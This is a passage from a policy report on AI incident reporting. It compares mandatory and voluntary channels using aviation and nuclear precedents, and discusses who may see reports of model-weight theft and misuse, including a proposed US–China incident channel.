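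The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Department of Homeland Security the task of setting up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, hospitals and energy companies already have similar centres, where members warn each other about attacks. But *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that the plan is aimed at critical infrastructure that uses AI, such as power companies, and leaves out frontier model developers. In June 2026 the paper was still calling for a centre that would include them.

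Gekker and colleagues also want a dedicated centre. The industry leaders, officials and experts they consulted ranked information sharing second among the priorities for AI security. Their suggestions include membership fees, rules on what rivals can tell each other under competition law, and a requirement to contribute in return for access. They would put speed ahead of completeness, because a weakness discovered today may no longer matter in a few months.

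OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also publish accounts of how people have misused their products. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Google's reports concentrate on hackers, many of them state-backed, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's also cover fraud and influence campaigns.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | What is known of its use | What a company may leave out |
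|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can report; trusted contributors receive the results | Anonymized incidents | No public count of reports is known | Anything |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | The agreement exists; no public count is known | Whatever it prefers not to share; outsiders can't check |
| Planned federal centre | Critical infrastructure companies and agencies | Threats to AI security | Still a proposal in mid-2026 | Not settled |
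| Published misuse reports | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Selected cases, often with the methods used | Anyone can read them | Any case, and the total number of cases |

The published reports are the most useful of these to outsiders. They have made it possible to describe the GTG-1002 campaign and the large distillation campaigns in detail, and they often include signs that help other companies recognize the same group. But each company decides which cases to include. In the about 20 months to October 2025, OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, described more than 40 malicious networks. Readers can't tell whether those were nearly all the networks it found or a small selection.

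The companies also write mostly about customers they caught, which makes them look vigilant. A report on misuse that went unnoticed for six months would be more useful to other developers, but also more embarrassing. OpenAI left the Medicare breach out of the six cases it published in September 2026, which shows how much a selective account can omit even when every case in it is accurate.

### Learning and blame

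Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish between reporting that helps people learn from incidents and reporting that holds companies accountable for harm. They found that few systems do both, because the two purposes usually require opposite designs.

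| Design decision | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A body with no power to punish | A regulator |
| Which events | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Often confidential | Known to the regulator |
| What follows | Analysis and warnings | Investigation, orders to fix the problem, fines |

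Legal protection makes people more willing to report. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in court. But physicians may not do what they say they would, and a company has more lawyers than a physician does to advise it against reporting.

Accountability has measurable benefits too. Kesari (2023), whose work Wei and Heim discuss, found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The prospect of having to admit a breach may have led companies to improve their security. Mandatory reports are also the main source of information in some fields. Manufacturers, which must report by law, send an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the American database of problems with drugs and medical devices.

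*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes reports of harm partly as a way for existing regulators to discover risks and act on them. Complete protection for every report would prevent this, but a channel with no protection would receive few reports of near misses.

AI incident reporting should therefore combine a narrow legal duty to report grave events with a protected voluntary channel for near misses and minor attempts. Wei and Heim suggest a similar combination, but their study excludes attacks on AI systems, so it doesn't address reports that could help future thieves.

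### Europe's aviation rules join the two

The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in civil aviation. Pilots, engineers, controllers and some other staff must report certain types of event, such as a near collision or a fire on board, within 72 hours of learning of them. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the national authority.

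Every airline, airport and maintenance company must also run a voluntary system for anything else its staff consider unsafe. A mechanic might report that two similar parts are easy to confuse, even though nobody has fitted the wrong one. Staff can choose whether to report, but the employer must pass a report on to the authority if it sees an actual or potential risk to safety.

The company must also study the risk. It must send the authority its first findings within 30 days and normally finish the study within three months. National authorities store both kinds of report without the names of the people involved and share them through a European database.

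Most of the protections are the same for both. Authorities may use the reports only to improve safety, not to assign blame. States must generally not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach of the rules if they learned of it only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

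The European rules are evidence that mandatory and voluntary reports don't need to be strictly separated. The same company and authority can handle both, as long as the law limits how they use the reports. The European duty to report is also broad enough to cover many near misses. People can be required to report these because a report rarely leads to punishment.

AI differs from aviation in who needs protection. A pilot who reports a wrong turn usually confesses a personal mistake, and the European rules mainly protect such people. The theft of model weights may instead result from a company's decision to save money on security. An AI law could protect individual employees in both mandatory and voluntary reporting, but spare the company a penalty only when the report is voluntary. After a grave event, the regulator should still be able to investigate the company and order it to fix its security.

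The voluntary channel should also have an operator other than the regulator, just as NASA runs ASRS. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. European countries, however, can each choose their aviation authority or another independent body to receive reports. In the United States, NIST could run the channel, as Croxton and colleagues propose for their hub.

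Two operators could confuse people about where to report. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlapped. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center instead gives callers a single contact point for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and its staff pass each report to the right agency. An AI incident form could ask what happened, what was taken and whether anyone was hurt, then direct the reporter to the right channel before asking for details.

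Some developers might report a grave event to the voluntary channel to gain its protection. To discourage this, the voluntary office could follow NASA's treatment of accidents and crimes and forward any such report to the regulator. The legal deadline would keep running until the regulator received it. The form should warn developers of this, because one unexpected referral could discourage other companies from using the voluntary channel.

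### Sorting five events

These hypothetical events show how the two channels could work. The sorting uses the thresholds suggested earlier, which are wider than those in American law.

| Event | Channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor copies closed weights to a private server; nobody has used them yet | Mandatory | The first days matter most, and waiting for harm would waste them |
| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and surgeons cancel operations | Mandatory | The model gave substantial help with a serious crime |
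| An engineer leaves a login in public code for an hour; complete records show that nobody used it | Voluntary | It is a near miss that outsiders would probably never discover |
| A rival appears to have collected 400,000 answers through false accounts | Voluntary | It is below the suggested limit of a million exchanges, but other developers may recognize the accounts |
| An intruder spends two days on a machine that can reach the weights; the records for one day are missing | Mandatory | The developer can't rule out a theft |

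The third and fifth events differ mainly in the quality of the records. If the engineer's company had no record of who used the login, it could not know that the event was only a near miss, so it should report the event under the mandatory rule. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty to report by keeping poor records.

The fourth event could later require a mandatory report, if the developer finds more accounts belonging to the same rival and the total passes a million. The developer shouldn't face a penalty for having used the voluntary channel first, since it had no duty to report at that point. A penalty would encourage other developers to wait until they had counted every account before telling anyone.

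The developer in the fifth event might object that its weights were encrypted, so a copy would be useless to the intruder. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach reporting laws, and Kesari found that companies then failed to report even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. An AI law should therefore exempt encrypted weights from reporting only if the developer can show that the intruder never had access to the key. The developer in the fifth event can't show this because the necessary records are missing.

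## Who may see the reports

A report that explains how a thief got in is useful to other developers but also to other thieves, so someone has to decide who the office shares it with, how soon and in how much detail. A company with an intruder in its network needs a warning within hours. Analysts looking for patterns need the details but can wait months. The public needs enough information to judge the developers and the government, but seldom needs it the same day.

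### Three uses at three speeds

The nuclear system serves these readers separately, through an emergency website, a restricted database and a yearly public total.

Separating urgent warnings from the database would suit AI even better than it suits radioactive material. A stolen gauge may lie in a garage for months, but a thief can pass on a two-terabyte model in an afternoon. However, the IAEA's emergency website connects officials designated by governments, and in AI the people who can act mostly work for companies, such as a cloud provider that is about to delete a server or another developer that uses the same contractor. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to pass information to vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, to the public.

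The warning system would therefore need company security teams on its list, and someone on duty at both ends so that warnings don't go unread, as OpenAI's did in Australia. A warning can be short, since it only has to specify what to block or look for and can usually omit the name of the developer that was robbed.

The restricted database would need more changes. The IAEA limits its data to official use, so a company learns about a theft elsewhere only if its own government chooses to tell it. Under the same rule, the people who guard model weights would not have direct access to the lessons in an AI register. The office should write a separate analysis for developers that leaves out identifying details. It could also write reports for individual countries. Before a major public event, the IAEA prepares a report that only the host state can download, and removes it from the portal afterwards.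 An AI office could do the same for a country about to hold an election, using cases of AI-assisted influence campaigns elsewhere.

The yearly total is the hardest part to copy. It hides individual incidents well when 34 states send 236 reports, but a single theft in a country with four large developers would be easy to trace. Pooling figures from several countries would make tracing harder.

Outsiders also learn very little from totals. A reasonable compromise would be to publish an account of each mandatory report, naming the developer, after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the police need longer. Voluntary reports would stay anonymous. In either case, victims should be told of the incident at once.

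The nuclear database's terms of reference also task it with giving the media, when appropriate, reliable basic information about trafficking cases. An AI office could similarly correct a false rumour that someone had leaked a model. But if it denied false rumours and declined to comment on true ones, reporters would soon learn to read "no comment" as confirmation, so the office would have to answer all such questions or none.

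### What a report can give away

The dangerous parts of a report don't all stay dangerous for the same length of time.

| Content | Who could exploit it | When others may see it |
|---|---|---|
| A method of getting around a model's safeguards | Anyone, possibly against several developers' models | Developers at once; the public after they have fixed it |
| A model's help with a poison or pathogen | Anyone with the skill to follow it | A few specialists only, with no end date |
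| A weakness in the developer's security | The next thief | After the developer has closed it |
| Design and training details | Rivals | Never, unless the developer agrees |
| Users' conversations and account data | Blackmailers, or a government looking for critics | Leave them out; police can ask a court for them |

The second row differs from the first because developers can repair a safeguard, but nobody can repair a recipe that already works.

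Some details that seem harmless can help a rival or a thief. If a report gives the size of the stolen file, a rival can work out roughly how many weights the model has. If the file's hash is published, a thief who sees it would know that the developer had noticed the theft, and could alter the copy so that its hash no longer matched.

The most sensitive material is safest outside the register. The IAEA treats what is on its portal as "restricted", a label for information whose release could embarrass the agency or harm its interests, and requires a second login step to read it. It doesn't keep confidential documents there. An AI office could likewise leave server logs with the developer and record only that they exist.

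### One theft report and three kinds of reader

In the earlier example, someone used a contractor's login to copy a developer's weights to a rented server abroad. If the office divided its report as the nuclear form does, these would be sensible rules for each field:

| Field | Rival developers | Other member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | | | |
| Dates of the theft and discovery | Yes | Yes | Year only, at first |
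| Developer and model | No | Yes | After a year |
| What the thief took | Yes | Yes | In the yearly total |
| Where the copy went | No | Yes | No |
| Motive, if known | Yes | Yes | In the yearly total |
| Whether a copy is still at large | Yes | Yes | After a year |
| **Part 2** | | | |
| How the thief used the login | Yes, once the developer has blocked it | When the reporting country lifts its restriction | After other developers have checked their systems |
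| The contractor's employer | Only its other customers | The country where it is based | No |
| Hash of the file | No | Police, for use with cloud providers | No |
| Names, conversations and passwords | No | No; police ask separately | No |

The nuclear form works on the assumption that Part 1 is fairly harmless and Part 2 is sensitive. For rival developers, nearly the reverse is true. Rivals need to know the method, which is in Part 2, while the victim most wants to hide its own name and the model's, which are in Part 1. A single setting that restricts Part 2 would therefore show rivals the names but not the method.

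An AI form should therefore let the office release each field separately. This would add work and chances for mistakes, so the office would want a standard setting for each kind of reader and a reason for every exception.

### The routes that exist now

Article 78 of the EU AI Act governs what European authorities may do with the information they collect, including developers' incident reports. The authorities must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may ask only for what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties don't stop them from exchanging information or issuing warnings within the EU.

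Sharing with other countries is more restricted. Under Article 78(5), the European Commission and member states may give confidential information to a foreign regulator if it is necessary and they have an agreement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this provision, because the EU's AI Office will soon hold reports that matter for American security.

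The word "regulator" could be a problem. The United States has no federal AI regulator, since NIST has no enforcement role, and Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports by law and might qualify, but the US Constitution limits the agreements a state can make with foreign governments. The federal government would probably have to name an authority first.

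American state laws also restrict who may see reports. SB 53 lets California forward reports of critical safety incidents to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't list foreign governments. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the state must limit access to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these assessments may contain the information most relevant to national security. They argue that this information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

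In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The framework could help officials in two countries classify the same theft in the same way, but it does not provide a channel for confidential reports. The closest equivalent to a network of points of contact is the group of national AI institutes that nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024. The nine include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The group's members know each other and have tested models together, but their joint work has been on measurement rather than incidents.

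### The American–Chinese channel

In September 2026 China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the single sentence in which each government announced the agreement. The two sentences match, except that the Americans wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

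Officials have added little since then. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the US-China channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert.

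Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By late November, there was no public report that the incident channel was working.

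Experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an alert when an autonomous agent breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Neither test would cover the theft of model weights that nobody had used yet.

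Triolo also thinks both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The US government can't pass on an alert about an incident that a developer hasn't reported to it. No federal law requires developers to report these incidents, and California's law rarely does.

### When a member is the thief

Suppose the stolen weights went to the intelligence service of a country that belongs to the register. The developer's government has good evidence but can't publish it without exposing its sources. If it files a normal report, the suspect receives a copy and learns that the victim has noticed the theft.

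The main text of the IAEA's guidelines has no rule for a member implicated in an incident. Because reporting is voluntary, another state can delay reporting the incident or not report it at all. If it does report, it can restrict Part 2, but the restriction described in the guidelines applies to every member, not just the implicated one. It can also contact other governments directly.

In practice, the nuclear database lists incidents under the country that reported them, and a state can record what its police seized without saying who was to blame. Bulgaria and France could therefore report uranium that American officials traced to Russia, while Russia acknowledged nothing. The other members got the facts of the seizures, but the database did not help establish where the uranium came from.

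An AI register could keep this separation between the event and the accusation. It would also need a way to hide an entry from a named member for a limited time, say 90 days, with the secretariat's approval. The nuclear database numbers its incidents in sequence within each month, so a member that could see numbers 3 and 5 would know that someone was hiding number 4. Members can also search its statistics, so two of them could detect a hidden case by comparing their totals. The AI register would therefore need to number its incidents randomly and leave hidden cases out of everyone's statistics until it released them.

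Even then, a government might not trust a secretariat that employed citizens of the suspected state. It would probably share the evidence with a few allies through its intelligence services and later send the register a brief entry or nothing. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority in AI security, followed by information sharing. A register can help victims compare such thefts but does little to deter spy agencies from committing them.

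### Allies only, or rivals too

Starting among allies would make leaks less likely. If each member country gives five people access, as the nuclear database allows, and each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a given report, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 5% with ten countries (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 52% with 145. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report, confidential reporting stopped being worthwhile when the chance of a leak passed about one in three, which would happen at around 80 countries. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and people don't leak independently of each other, but a developer's lawyers would make the same kind of argument.

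Allies could also more easily reach the confidentiality agreements that Article 78(5) depends on. They would be less likely to suspect each other of the thefts they report, although allies do spy on each other.

One reason to include rivals is that incidents won't stay among allies. A thief can rent a server in any country, and the main frontier developers outside the United States are Chinese. A criminal gang that robs an American developer this year may rob a Chinese one next year. Accidents are another reason. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack by the other while the two have no shared criteria for alerts. If an agent broke into a Chinese power company during an American test, it would look like an American operation until someone explained it.

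The United States and Russia both belong to the nuclear database, so rivalry doesn't rule out sharing reports. But a stolen radioactive gauge usually has no strategic value, while the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a contest. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Triolo thinks an incident channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

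Allies and rivals don't need the same access. Interpol already receives only Part 1 of nuclear reports, which is a precedent for showing one member less than the others. Allies could exchange both parts of the AI form, while rivals could share a much shorter alert covering what is happening, whether it has stopped, which systems are in danger and whom to call. The alert would leave out model names, methods and hashes. It would work well for accidents and for criminals whom both sides want to catch, but a victim that suspected the rival itself of theft would probably not use it.
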